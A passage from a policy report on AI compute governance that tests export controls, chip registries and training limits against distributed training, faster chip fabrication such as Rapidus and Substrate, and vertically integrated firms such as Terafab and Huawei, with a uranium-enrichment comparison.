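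Efficiency gains move dangerous clusters down this scale. The 37,000 H100s in the earlier example are easy enough to find, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same capability will need fewer than 10,000 in about nine months and fewer than 1,000 in about two years. Even without those gains, a developer evading the rules could complete 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 H100s in 11 months.

Once governments can no longer find every dangerous cluster using satellites and power records, they need a record of every chip. The draft would put inspectors in logic fabs, memory plants, packaging plants and server factories. Production would stop at any plant they could not monitor. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to a member state, would require the consent of both leading powers. The coalition could also cap yearly chip output so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave.

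Here the small number of suppliers is essential, and so is Taiwan's cooperation. Taiwan is outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty but lets IAEA inspectors in through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for TSMC. They also expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large HBM capacity. That test would miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory, so the definition would have to be wider.

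| Rule | Firms that must cooperate | States that can compel them | How a developer could get round it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | The largest developers | The EU, California and New York, if the developer does business there | Train below the line | Models below the line match older ones above it |
| Cloud customer checks | Every provider with a large enough cluster | Each provider's host country | Own the chips, or split the work | A developer releases a model that no provider reported |
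| Licence to train | Developers | The developer's home country | Train abroad or in secret | Evaluators find a run that nobody declared |
| International limit | Developers, chipmakers and owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | The United States and China, with Taiwan's help | Hide chips, or train across small sites | Factory output exceeds declared chips |

### Training across many small sites

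Chips that train a model together normally exchange results at every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one building. Researchers are developing methods in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their copies, so ordinary long-distance links can be enough. According to Barnett, both frontier companies and smaller groups were still publishing improvements to these methods in 2026.

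Splitting a training run across several sites could weaken the draft agreement's limit on clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest set anyone could keep without monitoring, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which training is banned. This assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Eight such sets in different towns would take three months if merging the copies wasted no work, or six months if it wasted half. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 a set, the chips would cost about $4 million.

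The draft forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also bans research into training methods that would escape monitoring. But inspectors would first have to discover that the eight sets were connected, and owners would not have to register sets this small.

Barnett lists several possible responses. Governments could cap the memory in an unmonitored cluster, which would limit the size of the model each site can hold. They could lower the permitted cluster size, but would then have to inspect many more owners. Internet providers could look for unusual transfers between sites, though a skilled cheat might disguise them.

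A large run is harder to scatter in this way. At 10²⁶ operations, the 37,000 H100s would fill 37 sites of 1,000, and someone would have to buy, house and power them all. A register of new chips would probably reveal purchases on that scale, but a search for big buildings might miss the sites. Distributed training makes an international limit depend more on the chip supply chain. It has little effect on the reporting laws, because a developer must count its operations wherever it performs them.

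### Running a model that already exists

Training thresholds don't restrict finished models, which take far less hardware to run than to train. Barnett estimates that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the top open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a cluster small enough to go unmonitored under the draft agreement could hold a complete copy. Four Rubin GPUs would also be enough, since each has more memory.

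Someone who wanted thousands of copies working at once would still need a large cluster, since each copy takes 16 H100s and 37,000 H100s would hold about 2,300 copies. Large-scale use therefore remains visible, but a small group with one copy is much harder to find. Barnett thinks long reasoning may also remain visible if it takes a lot of compute to make a model dangerous that way.

Governments cannot easily undo a model's training. Developers spread copies of the model across many chips and save it repeatedly during training. Even if a company deleted every copy, it could not reliably prove this to a rival state. Barnett concludes that a government has to act before a dangerous model exists, because it would otherwise have to monitor what even small clusters are running. This is a strong reason to set a low threshold, and it counts against schemes that wait until tests find a dangerous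 capability in a finished model.

### Chips or algorithms

Capable models fall outside the reporting laws because algorithms improve and because some gains in capability now come after training. The supply chain explains almost none of this weakness. If fabs made twice as many chips, more training runs would cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and more developers would have to report.

For an international limit, both causes matter. One way to compare them is to count how many training runs of a given capability the world's chips could support. If the stock of compute doubles each year and efficiency improves sixfold, that number grows by a factor of 2 × 6 = 12 a year, or 144 over two years. If chip output only replaced old chips, the two-year growth would be 36. If algorithms stopped improving, it would be 4. On a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities that multiply, chips account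 for

log 2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 28%

of the growth and algorithms for the other 72%. If the stock triples each year instead, the chips' share rises to 38%. It reaches half only if the stock triples and efficiency improves at Barnett's lowest rate.

Compute and algorithmic progress are linked, because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of this research, which could speed up progress even if training runs stop growing.

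With a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents, inspectors could lose track of 37,000 chips, or roughly one in 1,100, before someone had enough for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. Two years later the stock would be 160 million and the same capability would need 1,000 chips, or one in 160,000. No inspectorate could keep records that exact. Scher and colleagues therefore combine their limits with a ban on much AI research, and Barnett thinks governments would need a restriction of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months.

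## Testing the levers against faster and smaller fabs

Chip fabrication could become faster if foundries shortened the cycle time, builders constructed and equipped fabs more quickly, or newcomers learned sooner how to make good chips. That learning tends to be the slowest part. Some people also worry about fabs small enough to hide, but few of the proposals for faster fabs would produce one.

### Shorter cycles at Rapidus

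Rapidus, a Japanese company set up in 2022 with heavy state support, wants to make 2-nanometre chips much faster than its rivals. In most fabs, some machines treat wafers in batches, so a wafer may have to wait until enough others arrive. Rapidus processes every wafer one at a time. The company expects this to cut the production cycle from a typical 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders, according to van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025).

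Those figures are targets, and the method has drawbacks. Some machines process fewer wafers when they handle them one at a time, which could make chips more expensive and even lengthen the cycle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Rapidus put its first wafers into the line on 16 June 2025 and had working transistors 24 days later, on 10 July, according to Converge Digest. That is quick, but a test transistor needs far fewer layers than a finished processor. In November 2026 the company was reportedly still struggling to make working SRAM, the fast memory cells inside every processor (Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, 2026).

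Shorter cycles would mainly help buyers who rush to order before a new sales control starts. With 120 days' notice, about what the Diffusion Rule gave, a foundry with a 120-day cycle could finish almost nothing it started after publication, but one with a 50-day cycle could finish everything it started in the first 70 days. At 6,000 wafers a month, the rate at which Rapidus plans to begin production, that is 14,000 wafers, though packaging would delay some of them. Officials can avoid this by giving less notice. The three days BIS gave in November 2026 would have been too short even for a 15-day cycle.

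Cycle time has little direct effect on tool controls, chip tracking and training thresholds. Its indirect effect is larger, because engineers learn from finished wafers. They get three rounds of results a year with a 120-day cycle and seven with a 50-day cycle.

### Quicker construction

Robots, prefabricated modules and AI planning could all speed up construction. No company has built a leading-edge fab mainly with robots, so the best evidence is how fast human crews already build and how much time that saves. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and opened its pilot line in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. That took 19 months, as fast as the Taiwanese average. But Rapidus plans to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, at least 49 months after it broke ground. Robots that halved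 the first 19 months would have saved nine or ten months, and only if ASML had also delivered its machine early.

The critical path shows why. In the earlier example, a new fab took 56 months: 10 for permits and design, 20 for construction, 8 for installation and 18 for the ramp. The lithography machines, ordered on the first day, arrived after 24 months. The table shows how speeding up each job would change the total time. In the right-hand column, the company is in a country under a tool ban and needs 96 months to develop its own lithography machines.

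| What gets faster | Company that can buy machines | Company that must develop them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 months | 122 months |
| Construction takes half as long | 50 | 122 |
| Construction and machines both take half as long | 46 | 74 |
| Only the ramp takes half as long | 47 | 113 |
| Construction, machines and ramp all take half as long | 37 | 65 |

For the company that can buy machines, halving construction time saves only six months, because the building is then ready before the machines arrive. Also halving the machines' delivery time saves another four months. Halving the production ramp by itself saves nine months, nearly as much as the other two together. For the company under a ban, faster construction saves no time.

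Quick deliveries also cut the time governments have to intervene, because a sales ban can only stop machines that have not yet arrived. If the company still orders on the first day, the deadline for a ban moves from month 24 to month 12, although the fab reaches full output only four months sooner.

Faster construction would therefore most weaken levers that rely on officials noticing a new fab, such as a registry or an international limit on training. Officials would lose some months of warning, though probably not years.

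### Learning to make good chips

Rapidus had almost every advantage a newcomer could have. It licensed IBM's 2-nanometre process, sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn it, and could buy EUV machines. The Japanese government has put in more than ¥2.35 trillion. Even so, the company missed an SRAM milestone in the summer of 2026 and has postponed full-scale production of its AI chips until at least April 2028, according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026). That is more than five and a half years after its founding. A country without the licence, training or machines should expect to take longer.

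Rapidus is also an early test of whether AI can speed up this learning. It processes wafers one at a time, so engineers can inspect each wafer, adjust the next one and use the measurements to train AI models that tune the process, according to a company statement on Design & Reuse. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the usual time to reach a commercial yield on an advanced process at about a year. Rapidus is aiming for three to six months.

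If Rapidus succeeded, the shorter ramp would matter more to regulators than the 50-day cycle. In the earlier example, officials had 39 months of warning and needed 33 to respond. A 50-day cycle would remove little more than one month. Cutting the ramp from a year to three months would remove nine and leave 30, three fewer than officials need. So far, Rapidus's yields are improving slowly.

AI also helps with chip design, which takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip. Google has used a machine-learning program to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips, though researchers dispute how much better it is than ordinary tools. Faster design would weaken sales controls based on performance limits. NVIDIA brought out a chip just below a new limit after 2022, and faster design would let companies do this sooner. But it would help chip tracking, because any security feature that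 needs a new circuit has to wait for the next design.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the organisation Forethought expect much more from AI. Their paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. AI systems could write better AI software, improve the chip designs and manufacturing processes that determine how much compute a chip provides, and eventually help to expand chip production, including the factories and the machines inside them. Each improvement would yield more AI labour for the next round. The researchers expect the feedback loops in chip technology and chip production to start more gradually than the software loop, but think they could still become very fast. They also expect growth that includes chip production to involve many countries and industries, whereas an explosion in software alone could concentrate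 power in one company or country. If they are right, officials could lose both the long warning times and the short list of suppliers that compute governance depends on.

Barnett is more sceptical about hardware and regards the idea of making AI chips without giant fabs as speculative. Chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and new processes have historically taken decades to mature.

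History cannot settle this disagreement, because human researchers set the pace. It depends on how much of those decades went on thinking and how much on waiting for wafers. Suppose that a new process takes 20 rounds of experiments, one after another, and that each needs 60 days of analysis and 120 days in the fab. The whole programme lasts

20 × (60 + 120) = 3,600 days,

or almost ten years. AI that did the analysis instantly would cut this to 2,400 days, still more than six and a half years. With a 50-day cycle as well, it would take 1,000 days, less than three years. If better simulations also halved the number of rounds, 500 days would be enough. AI would therefore speed up learning much more in a fab with short cycles, and a forecast that considers either change alone will underestimate the two together. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a count of the rounds that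 a real process needs.

### New ways to print a chip

Several start-ups hope to do without ASML's EUV machines. The best known is Substrate, an American company that uses X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and can print finer features. Researchers at MIT made the first working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s, but ordinary lithography kept improving, so the industry had no need to switch.

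Substrate has exposed wafers with the help of American national laboratories. It claims it can print every layer of a 2-nanometre chip in one exposure and halve the cost of a leading-edge wafer. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025), an article by SemiAnalysis, examines these claims. The analysts were impressed by the images but noted that the finest lines repeated every 36 nanometres, while processes of 2 nanometres and below need 20 to 22. Successive layers lined up to within 1.6 nanometres, against an ideal of 1.0 to 1.2. Even with favourable assumptions, their cost model gave a saving of 25%. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, but says the analysts on this article had no access to confidential information.

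Physics makes some of the remaining work difficult. A photon's energy rises as its wavelength falls, from about 92 electronvolts for EUV to about 190 at 6.5 nanometres. For the same dose of energy, about half as many photons reach the wafer, so chance variation in where they land matters more. The relative variation goes with one over the square root of the number of photons, so it rises by a factor of

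√(190 ÷ 92) ≈ 1.44,

or 44%. These random gaps and bridges are already an important cause of defects in EUV chips.

Patel and colleagues' best case is volume production at the end of the decade, after two years to mature the process, one year for customers to design chips and one to ramp up production. In *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (2025), Hutcheson, an industry analyst at TechInsights, mocked the press coverage of a little-known company with no product for sale.

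xLight, another American start-up, would replace only the light source inside an EUV machine. Its free-electron laser, driven by a particle accelerator, would stand outside the fab and supply up to 20 of ASML's machines. xLight had not exposed a wafer by October 2025, and by June 2026 it was in talks to raise $350 million, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. If it works, fabs will get more out of each EUV machine but will still need to buy the machines from ASML. A third company, Inversion Semiconductor, is developing its own accelerator-based system, which it says will print more finely and quickly than EUV (Li's *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*, 2026).

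None of this would make a fab easier to hide. Patel and colleagues say such accelerators are on the scale of whole fabs, and a light source that serves 20 machines makes sense only in a large plant. The new machines could still weaken export controls if they spread. Substrate plans to use its machines only in its own American fabs, where Washington could control them. But SemiAnalysis expects imitation and espionage, and says several Chinese teams are already working on similar light sources.

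Nanoimprint lithography could make smaller or older fabs more useful. A machine presses a patterned stamp into a soft coating, so it needs neither a bright light source nor giant mirrors. The Chinese start-up Prinano claims to have made photonic chips on 200-millimetre wafers without DUV machines and at 90% lower cost (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Photonic chips carry signals as light and generally need coarser patterns than an AI processor, so this is weak evidence that the method could make AI chips. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) also reports doubts about volumes and yields.

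The other method replaces silicon in the transistor with 2D materials, which are only a few atoms thick. Transistors this thin are easier to switch off, so in principle a larger one can match a smaller silicon one. The Chinese start-up Yuanjiwei has a pilot line and plans to reach the equivalent of 90 nanometres by the end of 2026, 28 nanometres in 2027 and 5 nanometres by 2029, without EUV, according to CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026). Its current design kit is for 500-nanometre chips. The silicon industry took about 25 years to get from 500 nanometres to 5, though a latecomer can copy many of the steps. The first target is due this month, so observers can soon check it.

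Yuanjiwei's pilot line uses 200-millimetre wafers, which have 44% of the area of the 300-millimetre wafers in leading fabs. The line would need more than twice as many wafers to make the same number of chips, but many older fabs already handle that size. The rest of the field is small. Nexstrom, which has a similar aim, raised $12 million in September 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexstrom raises $12M to commercialize wafer-scale 2D chip platform* (2026), while a single EUV machine costs about $225 million.

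Memory manufacturing could change sooner than processor manufacturing. Kepler Computing, an American start-up that has raised $468 million, plans to make high-density memory without EUV (Liang, 2026, *Kepler bets HBM can scale without EUV*). Washington could control Kepler's exports as it controls Micron's, so the company would not weaken the HBM ban, but a Chinese firm that copied its method might.

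### Faster growth and untracked chips

Faster production helps chip tracking if chipmakers cooperate and harms it if they refuse. If 40 million H100-equivalents exist when a registry opens and every maker registers its new chips, the unregistered share after n years is 1/gⁿ, as before. If makers that refuse to register supply a fraction u of new compute, the unregistered share is

u + (1 − u)/gⁿ.

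The table gives the position after four years, and sets u at a tenth for the two right-hand columns.

| Growth factor g | Unregistered share if all makers cooperate | Unregistered share if a tenth of supply does not | Unregistered H100-equivalents if a tenth of supply does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 35% | 42% | 47 million |
| 2 | 6% | 16% | 100 million |
| 3 | 1% | 11% | 360 million |

With full cooperation, the unregistered stock stays at 40 million H100-equivalents however fast the industry grows, and its share of the total shrinks sooner when growth is faster. If a tenth of supply goes unregistered, faster growth still lowers the unregistered share but multiplies the amount. An agency that wants to supervise most compute would be content with an unregistered share of 11%, but 360 million unregistered H100-equivalents would make an international limit on training meaningless.

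The table also assumes that all chipmakers speed up equally. If a faster process were available only to makers outside the registry, their fraction of supply would rise every year, and the unregistered share could start to grow.

### What happened with uranium enrichment

Governments have seen a chokepoint shrink before. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most uranium bombs need at around 90%. During the Second World War the United States separated it by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. One pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.0043, so getting from 0.7% to 90% takes at least

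ln(9 ÷ 0.0072) ÷ ln 1.0043 ≈ 1,700 stages,

where 9 and 0.0072 are the final and starting ratios. A gas centrifuge separates the molecules by spinning them. If each one raises the ratio by a factor of 1.3, about 27 stages are enough.

The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By contrast, a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes these figures from an article by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT.

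Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology have stopped working because the basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and nearly any state could now build one without controlled goods. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical resources, and says technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News' *Rethinking nuclear security efforts* summarises the finding that present-day policies would not have prevented those programmes. Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons.

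According to a commentary on LobeLog, the question has divided American nuclear experts since 1945 and one article is unlikely to settle it, though Kemp's proposed shift deserves serious debate. The history of particular programmes better supports the case for controls. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. When countries depend on foreign designs and parts, intelligence agencies can intercept shipments. In 2003, American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards. Controls that fail to prevent a programme can still delay or expose it.

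Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although others, including Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, enrich uranium with centrifuges. Treaties, inspections, alliances and a lack of interest must explain much of this restraint. A compute governance regime that lost its technical chokepoint could in principle rely on these too, but it would need to build them first.

Chipmaking differs from uranium enrichment in several ways. No one has found a technology that makes chip production smaller and cheaper, as the centrifuge did for enrichment. The methods closest to working use bigger and more expensive equipment, and a single EUV machine costs as much as 11 of Kemp's centrifuge plants. A bomb also needs a fixed amount of uranium, and Kemp notes that weapons technology has "remained static" while states' abilities have grown. Leading chips keep improving, so a country that masters today's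 process in 2035 will still be behind in a competition for the best AI. The owner of a hidden fab would also have to power its chips, and 37,000 H100s need about 47 megawatts before cooling, while a few kilograms of enriched uranium need none.

These differences give less protection to an international limit on training, because a fixed amount of compute may be enough to break it, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount. A wafer with 60 H100-sized dies yields 42 working chips at a 70% yield, so 37,000 H100s need

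37,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 880 wafers.

Making 36,000 H100s would take roughly 900 wafers, which is less than five days of output at the 6,000 wafers a month Rapidus plans to start with. A state with a secret fab making 100 wafers a month would need nine months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, two years later the same capability would need only about 1,000 H100s, or 24 wafers. The state would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and a working advanced process. Its plant could be small by industry standards, though, and the main obstacle would be know-how.

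### Verdicts for faster fabrication

Controls on chip sales can remain effective when production cycles are short if governments stop giving months of notice before new rules take effect. Faster fab construction barely matters, because a new fab abroad that uses American machines comes under the foreign direct product rule as soon as it opens. The controls would weaken if the target country learned to make comparable chips, but none of the new processes is close enough to production to make that happen much sooner.

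Quicker learning would weaken tool controls more than any other lever, while the other two changes would barely affect them. A working substitute for EUV in China would remove most of the value of the EUV ban, and Beijing would have no reason to announce it early. Substrate's best case and Yuanjiwei's target both fall around 2029, and projects of this kind usually run late. It is reasonable to count on the EUV ban until about then and to review it every year afterwards, based on wafers and yields, with little weight given to announcements. The memory controls deserve an earlier review because Chinese HBM output is already growing.

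Chip tracking would benefit from faster production by makers that cooperate, and quicker chip design would bring tracking's security features to market sooner. Tracking would become much less effective if a small, cheap process let makers outside the scheme supply a substantial part of new compute. A government that wants a registry should therefore open one before such a process exists, while it can still find every factory.

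Faster fabs would barely affect licences and reporting duties, except that more developers would cross the thresholds. An international limit on training is much more fragile, because a few hundred wafers from one undeclared fab could supply a prohibited training run. At present the scarcity of EUV machines and HBM makes that very difficult. If a new process needed neither, inspectors would have to search for fabs as well as data centres, and the agreement would depend much more on whether states wanted to keep it.

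## Testing the levers against firms that do every stage themselves

A chokepoint can also disappear when one company takes over the stages on both sides of it. Export controls and foundry checks apply when goods pass from one firm to another or cross a border, which happens less often in an integrated firm.

A Rubin GPU goes through at least five handovers. A memory maker supplies the HBM, TSMC delivers the packaged chip to NVIDIA, NVIDIA sells it to a server maker, the server maker sells the rack to a cloud company, and the cloud company rents it to a developer. Each time, two companies hold a record of the same transaction, and a government can tell either of them to refuse. If one company handled every stage and trained its own models, officials would see only the machines and materials it bought and perhaps the finished model it released.

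When one firm does every stage itself, its chips no longer change owner, but they may still cross borders. A company that sends its own chips to its own data centre in Malaysia still exports them and still needs a licence. Rules tied to borders should therefore work better on integrated firms than rules tied to sales.

### Foundry checks when the foundry is also the designer

The foundry due diligence rule is meant to catch customers who lie about their chips, in part by relying on a trusted packaging firm to count the transistors.

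Suppose that a foundry misses one dishonest customer in five, and that an independent packaging firm misses one in five of those that remain. Together they let through

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If the foundry also does the packaging and relies on the same paperwork, its second check adds little, and up to 20% could get through. The percentages are invented, but the second check is only worth having if it is independent.

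A firm that makes only its own designs has no outside customer to deceive it, but the firm itself may still want to supply a banned buyer. The same managers would then control the design files, the transistor count and the shipping records, so BIS would have to audit the firm directly. It can audit an American company by demanding records and threatening prosecution. To audit a foreign one, it would need the host government's help or some control over the company's chipmaking machines.

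### The plan for Terafab

Terafab is the most ambitious plan for an integrated chip plant. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX want to make and package logic and memory chips under one roof in Grimes County, Texas. The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). Intel is to supply its 14A manufacturing process.

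Musk's companies would use all the chips themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Some would go into Tesla's robots and driverless taxis, and others into data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit. SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI, so the group would make the chips, run the data centres and train the models.

Terafab's production targets have grown quickly. Digital Today's *Musk unveils Terafab blueprint mobilising Tesla, SpaceX, xAI* gives an early figure of 100,000 wafers a month. This autumn Terafab told Japanese toolmakers that it wanted a million a month after 2032, about 700,000 for memory and the rest for logic, according to 金融界's *马斯克Terafab的疯狂计划* (2026). Even that would fall short of Musk's stated goal of one terawatt of compute a year. At 42 working H100-sized dies per wafer, 300,000 logic wafers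 a month would give about 150 million processors a year. At 1.3 kilowatts each, including their share of server power, they would draw about 0.2 terawatts.

### How far it has got

Tesla broke ground on a research fab near Austin in April 2026. Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, reports that photographs of the main Terafab site from September show concrete foundations. Musk hopes for a working test chip from the research fab in May or June 2027 and volume production at the main site by the third quarter of 2028. He called these dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them, according to Cherney (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*.

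SemiAnalysis expects Terafab's research fab to take 15 months to build and another six to equip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. The first experimental wafers would then come around January 2028, about seven months after Musk's date for a working chip. Rapidus expects to take 30 to 35 months to go from its pilot line to mass production, and the same gap would put Terafab's volume output in the second half of 2030. Terafab might be faster, because Intel runs production fabs and can pass on more experience than IBM's research laboratory could give Rapidus.

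SpaceX's tax filings also suggest a slow start. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, collects the schedules that SpaceX gave Texas officials. They show taxable property on the site worth only $40 million this year and less than $200 million next year, rising to $4.2 billion in 2028 and more than $10 billion in 2029. The 2028 figure is a quarter of the $16.8 billion announced for the first phase. The filings predate that announcement, and taxable value is only a rough guide to spending, but a fab with a quarter of its equipment would make few wafers.

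The partners have also promised little. Neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project, according to the risk factors quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI*. SpaceX's agreement with the county requires $5 billion of investment by the end of 2030, with a 10% margin, but lets the company leave on 30 days' notice. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* that suppliers and analysts doubt the schedule and the demand.

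### What Terafab would still have to buy

Terafab would depend on ASML as much as TSMC does. Using Intel's process does not change this, since Intel itself prints some layers with ASML's newest EUV machines. A rough estimate shows how many machines the long-term plan implies. Suppose that a logic wafer needs 25 EUV exposures, a memory wafer needs 5, and a machine makes 3,000 exposures a day, or 90,000 a month. The plant would need

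(300,000 × 25 + 700,000 × 5) ÷ 90,000 ≈ 120 machines,

which is about 17 months of ASML's planned output for 2027.

In the spring, an analyst quoted in EE Times' *Intel enters pact with Tesla and SpaceX for Terafab* said that ASML had allocated its whole order book through 2027 to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The analyst expected Terafab to be more like an expansion of Intel's fabs than a separate venture. Since then ASML has included Terafab's demand in its capacity plans for 2027 and 2028, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*, and the first EUV machine should reach the research fab in mid-2027. Shilov (2026) reports in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* that Musk also insists on running the plant without TSMC. Asked in October whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk did not answer directly but thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries.

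The plant needs many other suppliers too. Musk's team has contacted Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, according to TrendForce, and Terafab's buyers visited Japanese toolmakers in November. Some of these companies are short of parts themselves. *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (Wang, 2026) describes delays that would push delivery of a component ordered in September 2026 to January 2030.

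Terafab would therefore shift power between governments. Taiwan and South Korea would have no say over chips whose processors and memory came from Texas, but the Netherlands and Japan would, because the plant could not expand without their machines. SpaceX also expects to keep buying much of its compute from outside suppliers, and Musk's companies plan a cluster of 440,000 Rubin GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. For some years, most of their AI chips will still come from NVIDIA and TSMC.

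### Huawei and the cloud companies

Integration can start from either end of the supply chain, and its effect on a control depends on which stages a company takes over.

| Company | What it does itself | What it still buys | Handovers that disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon | Chip design, data centres, renting out compute | Fabrication, HBM, packaging | The sale of the finished chip |
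| Terafab and its owners, as planned | Fabrication, memory, packaging, data centres, model training | Machines, materials, Intel's process | Foundry orders, HBM sales and chip sales |
| Huawei | Chip design, servers, cloud services, with growing ties to fabs and toolmakers | Fabrication at SMIC, most HBM, many machines | Purchases from foreign toolmakers, gradually |

When Google or Amazon puts a chip of its own design in its own data centre, nobody sells the chip. Officials can still count it because, like NVIDIA's chips, it goes through TSMC's packaging lines. Monitoring after that is weaker. NVIDIA's location software covers NVIDIA's chips, which other companies own, whereas a cloud company that designs its own chips would hold the secret keys, run the servers and report on itself. It could, for example, give two chips the same key and declare only one. Regulators could prevent this by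 having the packaging plant or an outside inspector install the keys.

Huawei's integration removes a different kind of handover, the purchase of foreign machines, which Washington can block. Each time a Huawei-backed toolmaker such as SiCarrier replaces a foreign machine, there is one fewer sale that the Netherlands, Japan or the United States could refuse. Washington would lose little if Huawei also made the chips itself, because it could never supervise deliveries from SMIC to Huawei inside China. Huawei's output is still less than 4% of NVIDIA's in compute, so its control over more stages has not yet made up for poorer machines and scarce memory.

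It can also be hard to tell who owns a fab. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that Huawei was acquiring and building fabs under other companies' names. The Entity List identifies companies by name, so a toolmaker may sell to such a fab without knowing who controls it. Controls that cover a whole country avoid this problem. The MATCH Act would impose such controls on immersion machines.

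### Inspecting one large site

A single plant has advantages for a regulator. Nobody can hide a building of 100 million square feet, and Musk announced the project more than two years before its target date for volume output. Because SpaceX applied for tax breaks, its spending schedule is already public. Chips that the owner never sells also don't pass through the resellers and freight firms that have handled smuggled chips.

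Counting the chips would be harder than finding the plant. TSMC's shipping records and NVIDIA's purchase records can be compared, but an integrated plant has only its own. An inspector might try to work out the number of chips from the number of wafers, which the plant buys from outside. At 60 H100-sized dies per wafer, 300,000 wafers a month hold 18 million dies. If the company said that 69% of them worked when the true figure was 70%, it could divert

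18,000,000 × 0.01 = 180,000 working dies a month.

That is almost five times the 37,000 needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector would have to count every die at the packaging stage and watch the plant destroy the rejects.

Orbital data centres would cause another difficulty. American export regulations do not count launching an item into space as an export, so SpaceX would not need an export licence to put its own chips in orbit. Officials could track the satellites, but nobody could visit them to check what the chips were doing.

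A company of this size also has more bargaining power with its regulator. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025, and all five American crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station. The government would find it hard to halt the chip plant of a contractor it depends on so much. State officials have already faced this kind of pressure. In *Everything's bigger in Texas*, Hong (2026) quotes a warning in a tax application that the project would "likely be relocated outside Texas" without the requested tax break.

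SpaceX and the government depend on each other, since SpaceX earns money from government launches and could lose contracts by breaking the rules. But NVIDIA's success in delaying action on Megaspeed suggests that officials give way to important companies even when the evidence is serious. A plant like Terafab would be easier to inspect than a long chain of suppliers if the rules were in place before it opened. Strict rules would be much harder to introduce once the government also relied on the plant's chips.

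### Verdicts for vertical integration

Controls on chip sales would have less reach over American companies that made their own chips. BIS licenses the sale or transfer of chips, so a company that made chips in Texas and rented them to a Chinese customer from a Texas data centre would not need a licence. BIS also influences data centres abroad by threatening to withhold the next generation of chips, and that threat would have little effect on a company that made its own. The Remote Access Security Act would cover the rental, so integration strengthens the case for passing it. But BIS would have fewer resellers to police, and shipments abroad would still need licences.

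Tool controls hold up best, as long as the integrated firms don't make their own chipmaking machines. Terafab would be one more large customer for the same few toolmakers. Huawei is the greater concern because it is moving into toolmaking. The controls would be failing if Chinese fabs made Ascend processors in volume, using Chinese lithography machines for the most demanding layers. A rise in the number of companies Huawei owns would matter much less.

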